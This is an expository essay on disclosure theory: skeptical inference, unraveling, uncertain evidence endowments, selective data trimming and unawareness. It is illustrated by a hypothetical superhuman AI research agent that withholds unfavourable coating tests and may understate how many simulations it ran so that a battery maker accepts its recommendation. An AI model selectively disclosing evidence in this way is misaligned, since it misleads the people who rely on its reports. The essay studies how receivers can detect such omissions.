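# Skeptical Inference When an Advisor Knows More Than the Receiver Can Imagine

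## How a receiver can draw conclusions from what an advisor leaves out

Skeptical inference is the practice of treating an interested party's silence as evidence. A seller or job applicant who wants a particular decision will tend to show the facts that help and withhold the rest. The person deciding can therefore infer that whatever is missing is probably unhelpful, since the advisor would have disclosed it if it helped. Economists worked out the consequences around 1980 in disclosure theory, a branch of information economics. They concluded that, under the right conditions, a skeptical receiver learns everything the advisor knows, even if the advisor would rather hide most of it.

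One of those conditions is that the audience knows what there is to hide. Someone buying a used car knows that cars have accident records and can notice when the dealer doesn't produce one. The condition may fail when the advisor understands the subject far better than the audience does, as a superhuman AI research system would. Below, the *advisor* (economists say "sender") holds evidence and chooses what to show, and the *receiver* sees what is shown and must decide.

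Suppose a battery maker asks an AI research agent which protective coating to put on its electrodes. The agent recommends one and attaches three test reports, which show that cells with the coating kept their capacity through long cycling, charged quickly, and survived storage in the heat. The reports are genuine and their results are reproducible. But the agent also ran other tests that it did not attach, and it is biased toward getting the firm to accept its recommendation, perhaps because its training rewarded recommendations that clients accepted. How much should the three reports raise the battery maker's confidence in the coating?

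### Why a true fact can mislead

The agent's three reports are *verifiable evidence*, meaning facts that an advisor can withhold but cannot fake. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, describes evidence as "hard information that establishes key facts regardless of incentives". Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives several examples of what is and isn't verifiable. A diamond's weight is verifiable because a third party can weigh the stone and the seller can guarantee the figure. A promise that the product will make the buyer happy is not verifiable, and neither is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, since nobody has defined "best". The agent's recommendation, "this is the right coating for you", is not verifiable evidence either.

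The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *The Bottom Line* shows how an advisor can mislead a listener with true facts. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and a "clever arguer" sells their services to whichever owner bids more. The owner of box B wins, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, and only then fills the space above with signs in favour of B. It has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds have more often than empty ones, and it is lighter than box A. The arguer leaves out any signs in favour of A. The conclusion depends only on who bid more, so it is not evidence about where the diamond is. The signs above it are real evidence, and the follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* on the site Read the Sequences, discusses how a listener should use them. If the listener simply updates on each true statement,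 an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the listener believe anything.

Yudkowsky's answer uses a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both cases equally likely at the start. A speaker flips it ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

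A numerical example makes the point clearer, this time using the coating instead of the coin. Suppose a good coating passes each test two times in three, a poor one passes one time in three, and the agent has run ten tests and shown three passes.

- If the agent picked those three tests in advance and would have reported them whatever happened, each pass doubles the odds. The odds reach 8 to 1, and the coating is good with probability 89%.
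- If the agent shows three passes whenever it has three to show, the receiver has learned only that at least three tests out of ten went well. Poor coatings manage that about 70% of the time. The probability is 59%.
- If the agent shows every pass it has, the other seven tests failed, and the probability drops to 6%.

The same three genuine reports support three very different conclusions. The middle case is that of the clever arguer, whose reports become weaker evidence as the arguer has more results to choose from. If the agent had run thirty tests instead of ten, three passes would leave the probability at 50.02%, so the receiver would learn almost nothing from them.

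The receiver should condition on both the fact and the advisor's choice to show it. Yudkowsky finds the same structure in the Monty Hall problem, where a game-show host opens a door with no prize behind it and the contestant must decide whether to switch. Although the contestant sees the same open door in each case, switching is right if the host always opens an empty door, pointless if the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, and a mistake if the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize.

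None of this justifies ignoring an advisor. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing unwelcome evidence on the grounds that it was filtered, and notes that a blue stamp on box B is still evidence. Someone who already knows the other side's best arguments has no reason to assume that the advisor left out others. The danger of being misled is greatest for a listener who is new to the question and has heard only one side, as the battery maker has.

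### Unraveling

The advisor in the coin example follows a fixed rule, but in disclosure theory the advisor can consider how the receiver will react, which changes the result a good deal.

The coating might let a cell last 800, 500 or 200 charge cycles, and the battery maker considers the three equally likely. The agent knows which is true and has a test that would prove it. The battery maker orders more coating the longer it expects the cells to last, and the agent wants a large order.

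Suppose the firm at first draws no conclusion from silence and assumes that an agent that shows nothing has an average coating, worth 500 cycles. An agent with an 800-cycle coating then does better by showing its test. Once the firm realizes this, it knows that a silent agent's coating is worth either 500 or 200 cycles, with equal probability, or 350 on average. An agent with a 500-cycle coating, which was content to stay silent before, now does better by showing its test too. The firm can then conclude that a silent agent has the 200-cycle coating, so that agent gains nothing by staying silent.

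Economists call this *unraveling*. The starting probabilities hardly matter. Suppose only one coating in a hundred lasted 200 cycles, and the rest were split evenly between 800 and 500. After the first step, a receiver who heard nothing would expect about 494 cycles on average, so an advisor with a 500-cycle coating would still disclose it.

Grossman reaches the same conclusion with an example about apples. A seller offers a closed box that, judging by its size, could hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they conclude that there are six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers treat a vague statement as they treat silence, by assuming the worst quality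 consistent with it. Grossman stresses that they need no experience with the seller, because they can work this out from the seller's motives alone.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a buyer who understands a salesman's habits can estimate the truth exactly, even if the salesman may conceal any of his data, as long as he can't misreport it. The salesman can always show everything, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer's estimate below the truth. Because the buyer understands his habits, the buyer's estimates are right on average across all the cases that might arise. Since none of them is too low, none can be too high either. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

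He also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman then shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. The battery maker is in a similar position with its three reports, and by being skeptical it can still form a definite belief about the tests it hasn't seen.

Milgrom and Roberts put the argument into a model with a single seller in 1986, and Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011) restate it in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*. The seller knows which of several quality levels its merchandise has. The buyer knows only the probability of each level and would buy more at higher quality. Before the sale, the seller may certify that the quality lies in some range, provided the range contains the truth. In the model's only sequential equilibrium (a pair of strategies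 in which each side responds sensibly to the other at every stage), the seller certifies a range whose bottom is the true quality, and the buyer assumes the quality is at the bottom of the range, so the buyer learns the true quality. Heifetz and colleagues derive this outcome by reasoning down from the best quality, as in the coating example, and they note that it is enough for each quality level to have a certificate that proves it exactly.

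Unraveling can fail when the receiver faces a yes-or-no choice, as the battery maker may well do. Lipman points out that unraveling requires the best type to gain something by proving itself. Suppose the firm adopts any coating that it expects to last more than 400 cycles. Unproven coatings average 500, so a firm that isn't suspicious adopts one even when the agent stays silent. The 800-cycle agent then has no reason to show its test, and the 200-cycle agent can get its coating adopted by staying silent too. There is a second equilibrium, in which the firm reads silence as failure and agents with coatings above 400 cycles show their tests, but nothing guarantees that the parties will reach it. In practice, the battery maker has to decide to read silence as failure and make sure the agent knows.

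### The argument in six premises

Behind all of these models is one argument, and it helps to write out what it assumes.

1. The facts the advisor shows are true.
2. The receiver knows which way the advisor leans.
3. The receiver can list the facts the advisor might hold.
4. The receiver can say how likely the advisor is to hold them.
5. The receiver can work out what a given silence implies.
6. An advisor with a favourable fact could show it.

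The facts an advisor leaves out are probably unfavourable to its case, and the receiver can work out how much to lower its estimate in response. This reasoning is called skeptical inference, and it leads to unraveling when the advisor anticipates it.

The founding papers assume most of these premises in their set-up, often in half a sentence. Grossman's buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples (premise 3), and they know that the seller knows the count (premise 4). Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that one could instead make the number of data items random and impossible to verify, but doesn't explore this. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the basic result and call them "often strong". Some concern markets, such as the absence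 of rivalry between sellers. Others closely resemble the premises above: sellers have complete information about their own quality, the distribution of available quality is public, and consumers form rational expectations about whatever sellers don't disclose.

These assumptions fail even in ordinary markets. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have not usually published their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Part of the problem is premise 5, the inference from silence to what it means. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory disclosure game in which senders showed good information and withheld bad. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback, even though the experimenters had laid out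 the game's possibilities for them.

An advisor's greater knowledge does little to weaken premise 1. The battery maker's engineers can rerun a cycling test without understanding everything the agent understands. Premise 2 is about motive, and greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a motive harder to see, although an AI system's motive may be obscure for other reasons.

Premise 3 is the weakest. The battery maker can list cycle life, charging speed, heat, cost and fire risk, and if the agent provides no fire test, the firm can conclude that the news on fire risk is bad. But suppose the agent has found that the coating reacts over several years with a trace additive in this firm's electrolyte, through a mechanism no chemist has described. That reaction isn't on the firm's list, so the firm doesn't notice that the agent left it out. The engineers might understand the problem within minutes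 if the agent showed it to them, but premise 3 requires them to have thought of it beforehand. Economists call the firm's state *unawareness*: it has never conceived of the possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

Premise 4 weakens because the firm may not know how much evidence the agent has. A firm can guess what a laboratory with two technicians has had time to test in six months, but it has much less idea what an agent that runs thousands of simulated experiments has looked into. If the agent doesn't mention a result, it may simply never have run the test. The difference between ten tests and thirty was enough to make three genuine passes worthless as evidence. Premise 5 also weakens, because working out what a missing result implies may require chemistry that only the agent can do.

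When premise 6 fails, the honest advisor suffers. In Lipman's example, someone who can play the piano proves it by playing, but nobody can prove that they *can't* play. Some favourable facts are hard to prove for the same reason. An agent whose tests all went well cannot easily prove that it hasn't withheld a bad one. Other favourable facts are provable in principle but too hard to convey. Grossman sets aside the case of a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take four years of medical training to explain to the patient. If the agent's best reason for the coating is a calculation that no engineer at the firm can follow, the agent may leave it out, and a firm that treats the omission as bad news will turn down a good coating.

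## When the receiver does not know how much evidence the advisor holds

Suppose the battery maker's list is complete, so premise 3 holds. The maker knows every test the agent could have run on the coating and what each result would mean, but not which tests the agent has run. If the agent shows no fire test, the coating may have burned, or the agent may never have tested for fire.

That second possibility is enough to stop unraveling. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold earnings forecasts when publishing one would move the share price without changing the earnings. In his model, investors cannot be sure that the manager has a forecast, and a manager without one cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended this model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Economists call the full set of facts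 an advisor holds, shown or not, the *evidence endowment*. In Dye's model, the endowment is either one fact or nothing.

### One test that may not exist

The coating's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so the average is 0.5. With probability *q*, the agent has a test that proves the exact quality; otherwise it has no evidence. An agent with a test can show it or pretend to have none, while an agent without one can only stay silent. As before, the firm orders more coating when it expects higher quality.

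An agent with a test shows it whenever the true quality is higher than the quality the firm would infer from silence. So there is some cut-off *x*, and agents with coatings below *x* hide their tests. Two groups are then silent:

- Agents with no test make up a share 1 − *q* of all agents, and their coatings average 1/2.
- Agents hiding a test make up a share *qx*, and their coatings average *x*/2.

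The average quality behind silence is therefore

((1 − *q*)/2 + *qx*²/2) / (1 − *q* + *qx*).

An agent whose coating is exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so this average must equal *x*. Multiplying out gives *qx*² + 2(1 − *q*)*x* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*x* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*.

If the agent has a test half the time (*q* = 0.5), the cut-off *x* is 0.41. The firm lowers its estimate of a silent agent's coating only from 0.5 to 0.41, so an agent whose coating is worse than that can stay silent, and the firm can't distinguish it from an agent with no test. The cut-off falls to 0.24 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.09 at *q* = 0.99. When agents rarely lack a test, the cut-off is close to the square root of the chance that they lack one. A one-in-a-hundred chance lets agents with the worst 9% of coatings go undetected, and the chance would have to fall to about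 one in ten thousand to reduce that to the worst 1%.

Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that any continuous distribution of quality on a bounded range, not just the uniform one, has exactly one such cut-off. This cut-off is always below the average quality, and it falls as evidence becomes more likely.

The cut-off is also the lowest value that silence can have. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that any other cut-off, higher or lower, would make the advisor's silence worth more on average. With *q* at 0.5, for example, silence is worth about 0.43 whether the agent hides everything below 0.2 or everything below 0.6. A firm that has *q* right and values silence at 0.41 will therefore not overvalue silent agents on average, even if it has misjudged how readily they hide results.

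### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the firm thinks the agent has a test half the time, when it has one 99% of the time. The firm values a silent agent's coating at 0.41, so an agent with a test hides any result worse than that. The coatings of silent agents average 0.21, so the firm pays for nearly twice the quality it gets. It believes that about 29% of silent agents are hiding a test result, when 98% are.

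A firm used to human laboratories is likely to underestimate how much evidence a far more productive agent holds. Overestimating is also harmful. If the firm assumes a 0.99 probability that an agent has evidence and the true probability is 0.5, it values a silent agent's coating at 0.09, although such coatings average 0.46. It then turns away many ordinary coatings whose sellers had no evidence to withhold.

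Being unsure about *q* is less of a problem than being wrong about it. If the firm thinks 0.5 and 0.99 equally likely, and the coating's quality is unrelated to which is true, it can use the average, 0.745, and value silence at 0.34. Premise 4 requires a probability, which can reflect a good deal of doubt about *q*, but the average has to be about right.

A firm with a long history of the agent's recommendations can check its estimate of *q* by counting how often the agent is silent. If the firm assumes *q* is 0.5 and values silence at 0.41, it should expect the agent to show no test in 71% of cases. If *q* is really 0.99, the agent will be silent in only 42%, and the firm would notice the gap after a few dozen recommendations. This works only while the agent thinks about one sale at a time, because an agent that looked further ahead could hold back some good results to seem less well informed.

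Jung and Kwon describe another check, which arises when outsiders discover bad news on their own and the manager then publishes a figure showing that things are not as bad as people feared. Investors can conclude that the manager had been withholding the figure. If a university laboratory reported that the coating degrades quickly, and the agent at once produced an older and slightly better result, the firm would learn something about how much other evidence the agent might hold.

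An advisor may also have a fact that it can't get across. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) includes Dye's model in a broader one where disclosure has a random cost that only the sender knows. An advisor with no evidence behaves like one facing an impossibly high cost, and so does an agent whose best argument is a calculation that no engineer at the firm could follow. When these costs are low or the quality is very uncertain, more uncertainty about the costs makes disclosure less likely. So the receiver's ignorance of the advisor's circumstances can lead the advisor to disclose less, and it also makes the advisor's silence harder to interpret.

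### Choosing one result from many

Dye's advisor has at most one fact and chooses only whether to show it, while the battery maker's agent may have hundreds and can choose the best to show.

Suppose a test comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if the coating is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The agent runs *N* tests and shows one favourable result if it has any. The probability that it has one to show is 1 − 0.4^*N* if the coating is good and 1 − 0.7^*N* if it is bad. On seeing the result, the firm should multiply its odds that the coating is good by the ratio of the first probability to the second, called the *likelihood ratio*. The table assumes the firm starts from even odds.

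| Tests run | Likelihood ratio of one favourable result | Chance the coating is good, after seeing it | Chance the coating is good, if the agent shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 67% | 36% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 54% | 6% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 50% | about 1 in 70,000 |

With twenty tests, a favourable result is almost no evidence that the coating is good, because a bad coating would almost always have produced one too. If the agent showed nothing, that would be strong evidence that the coating is bad, but this hardly ever happens.

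If the firm doesn't know *N*, it should average the probabilities of seeing a favourable result, not the likelihood ratios. Suppose it thinks the agent is equally likely to have run one test or twenty. The agent then has something to show 80% of the time if the coating is good and 65% of the time if it is bad, for a likelihood ratio of 1.23. Averaging the two ratios would give 1.5. The correct figure is lower because an agent with twenty tests nearly always has something to show, so a favourable result suggests that the agent ran twenty. The firm should raise its probability of that from 50% to 69%.

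In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) generalise Milgrom's model of a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data. Their sender sees *N* results and can show at most *K*. In the equilibrium they study, the sender shows the best *K*, and the receiver responds less favourably to the same *K* results as *N* rises. They measure how much information the sender conveys by the correlation between the truth and the receiver's action. In their example, balls lettered A to D are drawn from one of two urns, and the better urn holds more As.

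When the sender can show one ball, the predicted correlation is 0.48 with one ball drawn, 0.45 with ten and 0.05 with fifty. When the sender can show three, the correlation is 0.70 with three drawn, rises to 0.85 with ten and drops to 0.24 with fifty. It rises at first because weak results become rarer and more informative. A sender who draws ten balls and still has to show a C probably has the worse urn. With fifty draws, almost every sender has three As to show, whichever urn they came from.

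The collapse to zero requires a best possible result that everyone eventually reaches. Farina and colleagues point out that Di Tillio and colleagues found conditions under which selection from a larger pool conveys more when results are continuous. This suggests that the battery maker should ask for measured cycle counts instead of passes and fails. But a measurement is useful only if the firm has a good idea of *N*. Suppose cycle counts follow a bell curve, and a good coating beats a bad one by one standard deviation. The best of five tests on a good coating will on average fall slightly below the best of fifty tests on a bad one.

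In the main model, both sides know *N* and *K*. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the sender often knows *N* and the receiver doesn't, but they fix *N* to keep their laboratory experiment clean. For the simplest case, where there are two kinds of result and the sender shows one result, they check that the main predictions still hold when *N* is random. Even then, the receiver knows the odds of each value of *N*.

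### What it means to expect more evidence

A firm that learns its agent is more capable than it thought would naturally become more suspicious of what the agent leaves out. In *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, Rappoport (2025) works out exactly when this added suspicion is justified, for any number of facts of any kind.

He starts from the idea that an advisor with a lot of evidence can pass for one with less, by leaving some out. An agent with a heat test and a fire test can pose as an agent with only a heat test, or with neither. Compare two beliefs, *f* and *g*, that a receiver might have about the advisor's evidence. Belief *f* expects *more evidence* than *g* if, for every pair of endowments where an advisor with the larger could pose as one with the smaller,

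*f*(larger) / *f*(smaller) ≥ *g*(larger) / *g*(smaller).

In Dye's model, the condition is that every possible test has become more likely relative to having no test. The condition does not depend on the relative chance of heat tests and fire tests, since an advisor cannot pass off one as the other. It also does not depend on whether the extra evidence would be good or bad for the advisor.

Rappoport proves that when *f* expects more evidence than *g*, a receiver who holds *f* responds no more favourably than one who holds *g*, whatever evidence the advisor has and whatever the receiver is deciding. This holds in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, which is also the one that survives if advisors slightly prefer to tell the whole truth. Conversely, if the two beliefs allow for the same endowments but the condition fails for even one pair, there is some decision for which some advisor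 does better facing the receiver who holds *f*.

The converse means that expecting the agent to have more evidence is not enough to justify more suspicion of every report. Suppose the firm first thinks the agent has run no tests with probability 40%, one with 30% and two with 30%. It then learns that the agent is more diligent, and revises these to 10%, 60% and 30%. The expected number of tests has risen from 0.9 to 1.2. The chance of at least one test has also risen, and the chance of two is unchanged. Yet the firm should be less suspicious of an agent that shows a single pass, because two tests were as likely as one before and are now half as likely, which makes a hidden second test less likely.

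The theorem is harder to prove than it looks, because more evidence need not mean worse evidence. Rappoport gives the example of a prosecutor with two possible witnesses to a crime, one who was at the scene around 8 am and another who was there around 11. One witness who saw the defendant commit the crime helps the prosecution, but two such witnesses undermine its case, since the crime happened only once. Shifting probability from no witness to one therefore makes the average case stronger, while shifting it from one to two makes it weaker. The theorem still holds because of a property of the groups of advisors that end up looking the same to the receiver. In each group, the members with the least evidence, together with everyone in the group they could pose as, have cases that are on average at least as good as those of the whole group. Shifting probability toward the members with more evidence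 therefore cannot raise the average.

So an interested advisor always wants the receiver to think it has less evidence. Rappoport cites research finding that jurors who know more about forensics convict less often on the same evidence, so a prosecutor would rather have jurors who expect little evidence. The battery maker's agent has the same reason to understate how many simulations it ran. Because the agent has an interest in what the firm believes, the firm should look for that number somewhere else.

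### How much data to ask for

So far the agent has shown a few results picked from many. It could also hand over a large dataset with whatever looks bad removed. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2024) finds that a sender who is free to drop observations will often leave some failures in, trimming the data until it looks exactly like what a better product would have produced.

Gao's example is a company selling a weather-prediction algorithm. The table shows what a good and a poor algorithm would each produce in 1,000 forecasts, and what the seller of the poor one can submit.

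| Outcome | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm | Poor algorithm after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Predicted rain, it rained | 200 | 200 | 133 |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 100 | 300 | 67 |
| Predicted dry, it rained | 100 | 100 | 67 |

The trimmed records have the same proportions as the good algorithm's, so no statistical test on the submitted data would reveal the omission. Only the small number of records, 667, could reveal it, and Gao notes that an observer would need some prior idea of how much data the sender ought to have. The poor seller's 400 correct dry forecasts limit how many records it can submit while matching those proportions, because a good algorithm produces such forecasts one and a half times as often. Gao calls this ratio the *distinguishability factor*, and it is the only feature of the two distributions that affects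 the outcome.

The receiver should therefore base the *burden of proof* on the volume of evidence. Suppose the buyer knows that sellers have at most 1,000 records, that most have around 500, and that good and poor algorithms are equally common. More than 667 records in the right proportions prove that the algorithm is good, because no seller with a poor algorithm has enough records to trim them to that many in those proportions. With 500 records, the probability that the algorithm is good is 57%. With 333 or fewer, it is 31%, below the 50% the buyer started with. An honest seller with a good algorithm and a short history is therefore worse off than if the buyer had never asked for records, and sellers with poor algorithms and plenty of data gain what it loses.

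The less the buyer knows about how much data the seller has, the more room the seller has to deceive. As this uncertainty shrinks to zero, the deception disappears and the buyer learns the truth. If the buyer comes to expect more data, in the sense of Rappoport's ratios, every seller gets a weakly worse response.

Gao's model also suggests which data to ask for. If a result is ten times as common with a good product as with a poor one, an advisor with a poor product must start with ten times as much data to imitate an advisor with a good one. Recording outcomes in finer detail never hurts the receiver, so if storage is cheap, the receiver can announce that it will accept only the most detailed records available.

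A buyer who is unsure what ordinary data look like needs more evidence. If the buyer thinks the climate might be one where even poor algorithms get 45% of their forecasts right by predicting dry weather, proof requires 750 records instead of 667. Asking for a control group, such as a standard algorithm's results on the same days, doesn't solve the problem if the seller can drop records from that too.

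### When there is no upper limit

The buyer could set a burden of proof because it knew that nobody had more than 1,000 records. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang considers a case with no such limit. A new hedge fund trades with its own money for a while before it opens to outside investors. The manager then shows them the fund's recent weekly returns. Investors don't know when the fund started trading, so however long the record is, the manager may have left out earlier losses.

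Investors remain skeptical however long the record is, but they still learn a good deal, partly because the manager can choose only where the record starts and can't leave out bad weeks in the middle. Suppose the last four weeks were high, low, high and high. The last two weeks and the full four both have two more highs than lows, so they would look equally good to someone who took them at face value. In equilibrium the manager shows at least the full four, because managers of younger funds can't match a four-week record. Managers sometimes include early losses that they could have cut.

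Jiang also gives a simpler example in which an advisor can hold any number of units of evidence, and large amounts are more common when the news is good. An advisor with exactly one unit pretends to have none, since one unit is slightly bad news. All other advisors tell the truth. The receiver is 53% confident of the good state after seeing two units, 63% after three, and about 97% after ten. So skeptical inference can still work when the amount of evidence has no upper limit, if the receiver knows how quickly large amounts become unlikely. The firm would struggle to estimate that rate for a superhuman research agent.

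An advisor can also produce new evidence after seeing the results so far. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, up to a limit that only the sender knows. Their motivating example is drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug's approval, and which have sometimes concealed or delayed the results. Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Of 4,209 trials due to report results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019, about 41% did so within the year allowed.

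If the receiver knows the limit, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing. Say the firm knows that the agent can run at most twenty extra tests. The agent runs all twenty and shows the firm every result. They can even be tests that would give the same result for any coating, because their only purpose is to use up the agent's capacity to run others.

If the receiver doesn't know the limit, that proof isn't available. Suppose that after the public test the firm thinks the coating has an even chance of being good, and will place a medium order. It would place a large order if it were more than two-thirds sure. An agent that can run one more test can choose a decisive one, show the result if the coating is good, and say nothing otherwise. The firm can foresee this, so it holds silence after the public test against every agent, including those that had no further tests to run.

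Dai and colleagues compare the sender's payoff with what it would get if it could bind itself to run only the public experiment. When the receiver is almost sure of the sender's limit, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does nearly as well as it would with that commitment. When the receiver thinks many different limits are reasonably likely, and the sender's best public experiment leaves it tempted to run another, the sender does worse in every equilibrium. Uncertainty about the limit does not harm a sender whose public result already leads to the largest order, because that sender has nothing to gain from further tests.

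The advisor bears these losses, and the receiver may even benefit. If the receiver gives some probability to infinitely many limits, there is an equilibrium in which it assumes the worst state consistent with whatever it sees, and the advisor responds by revealing everything in the public experiment. But other equilibria also exist, so the receiver can't count on this one.

### Putting a ceiling on the advisor's evidence

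The battery maker should use a source other than the agent to find an upper limit on how much evidence the agent could have, and then demand more evidence than a bad coating could supply. For example, if the firm pays for the agent's computing, it can use the bill to work out the maximum number of tests the agent could have simulated.

Suppose the bill shows that the agent ran at most 500 of the tests from the table above, which come out favourable 60% of the time with a good coating and 30% with a bad one. One favourable result would be no evidence of a good coating, but 200 would be nearly conclusive. A bad coating produces about 150 favourable results in 500 tests and reaches 200 less than once in 100,000 attempts, while a good coating produces about 300. The firm can apply this standard without knowing how many tests the agent ran. However, an agent that has a good coating but ran only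 300 tests will usually fall short of 200 and fail to convince the firm.

The same approach works for a single fact. Because the value of silence falls as *q* rises, a firm that is sure *q* is at most 0.99 can value silence at 0.09 and know that it isn't overvaluing it on average. If the ceiling is close to 1, the result is close to full unraveling, and agents that really had no test are treated harshly. The firm might be able to lower the ceiling by sampling the agent's records.

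These models all assume that the receiver knows what evidence could exist. Kartik and colleagues state that everything in their model is common knowledge except the state of the world and what signals, if any, the senders have received. Farina's receivers know which letters are in the urns and in what proportions. Rappoport's theorem compares two beliefs that assign different probabilities to the same endowments, and the receiver knows which endowments an advisor could pass off as which others. Gao's buyer may not know how many forecasts the seller made, but it knows the four ways a forecast can turn out. Jiang's evidence can be infinite, yet the receiver assigns a probability to every possible record. Dai's receiver can't see the private experiments, but it can list the states they might reveal, and it needs that list to assume the worst.

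The battery maker could therefore set *q* at 0.99 for heat, fire and cycle life, and treat a missing result on any of them as very bad news. That suspicion still wouldn't lower its estimate to account for the slow reaction with the additive in its electrolyte, because the reaction isn't on its list of tests and so has no *q*.

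## When the receiver has never conceived of the omitted fact

The battery maker is unaware of the slow reaction with its electrolyte. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and places it a step beyond the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and give each one a probability. Under ambiguity, the person can list them but struggles to say how likely they are. An unaware person can't list them all because some have never occurred to them.

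Unawareness is easy to confuse with ordinary ignorance. A firm that doesn't know whether a coating burns usually knows that it doesn't know, and can ask. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) contrasts ordinary ignorance with the unawareness of a doctor who, fifty years earlier, had never conceived of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she had no answer, but nobody asked, so she didn't realize that she didn't know. Another example in the paper is the economist Oliver Hart, who didn't foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he had planned for a house he was having built.

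A firm that puts the chance of a reaction at one in a million is better placed than one that has never thought of it, because the first firm can still run a cheap test for the reaction, insure against it, or notice that a report doesn't mention it.

Inattention more closely resembles never having conceived of a fact. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes draws a detective's attention to what the dog did in the night. The detective objects that the dog did nothing, and Holmes replies that this was the curious incident. Fritz and Lederman (2015) point out in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* that the detective understood at once what Holmes meant. He had the concepts and wasn't using them, whereas some people lack the concepts altogether. The difference matters mostly for the remedy. A checklist helps a firm that forgot about fire, but nobody can write a checklist entry for a mechanism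 that no chemist has described. In a single sale with no reminder, the inattentive firm and the firm without the concept are equally exposed.

### Why the usual models have no room for it

In the models of the previous two sections, the economist writes down a set of states, Ω, each a complete description of how things might be. An event, such as "the coating burns", is the set of states in which it is true. What a person knows depends on which states they can rule out.

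Dekel and colleagues asked whether this framework can describe someone who is unaware of something. Write *K*(*E*) for the states in which the person knows event *E*, *U*(*E*) for those in which the person is unaware of it, and ¬ for "not". They impose three conditions on unawareness:

- *Plausibility*: someone unaware of *E* doesn't know *E*, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- *KU introspection*: nobody ever knows that they are unaware of *E* in particular. A person may well know that they are unaware of something, but can't know exactly what.
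- *AU introspection*: someone unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*.

The fourth condition, *necessitation*, concerns knowledge in general. It requires people to know anything that is true in every state.

These four conditions together rule out unawareness completely. Suppose the firm is unaware of the reaction. By AU introspection, it is unaware of that very unawareness. Plausibility then implies that the firm doesn't know that it doesn't know it is unaware of the reaction. But by KU introspection, "the firm doesn't know it is unaware of the reaction" is true in every state, so by necessitation the firm does know it. In symbols,

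*U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU*(*E*) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅,

which means that there is no state in which the firm is unaware of *E*.

Weakening the fourth condition doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues replace it with the requirement that someone who is aware of a statement knows the obvious truths about it, such as "if the coating burns, it burns". Unawareness then becomes possible, but a person who is unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything and know nothing.

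Economists had hoped to model unawareness with a looser version of the standard framework, in which people sometimes fail to draw conclusions from what they see. Dekel and colleagues test this approach on a variant of the Holmes story. If a man breaks in, the dog barks. If a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. One night neither happens. Holmes concludes that nobody came, while Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still thinks all three cases possible. Watson looks unaware, since he doesn't know that a man broke in and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. But under the natural definition of unawareness in this model, he is also aware of being unaware of that event, which makes no sense.

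They trace the problem to using states both as the economist's descriptions of the world and as the person's own. If the firm has never thought of the reaction, "the coating reacts with the additive" should be neither true nor false in the situations the firm imagines, but the standard framework requires it to be one or the other in every state.

Fritz and Lederman dispute the theorem's reach. They see no reason why the three conditions should hold in states that a model includes only to represent what a person considers possible. They construct a standard three-state model in which all the conditions hold in the state representing the real situation, yet the person there is unaware of something. However, they prove a new impossibility result that applies even to a single real state. It assumes that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A, and that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of each.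 They argue that important kinds of awareness violate the second assumption. But that assumption seems hard to deny for conception, since someone who can conceive of the additive being present and the coating reacting with it can presumably conceive of each half. The standard framework therefore still looks inadequate for the battery maker's problem, though for a different reason.

### Giving each player a smaller picture

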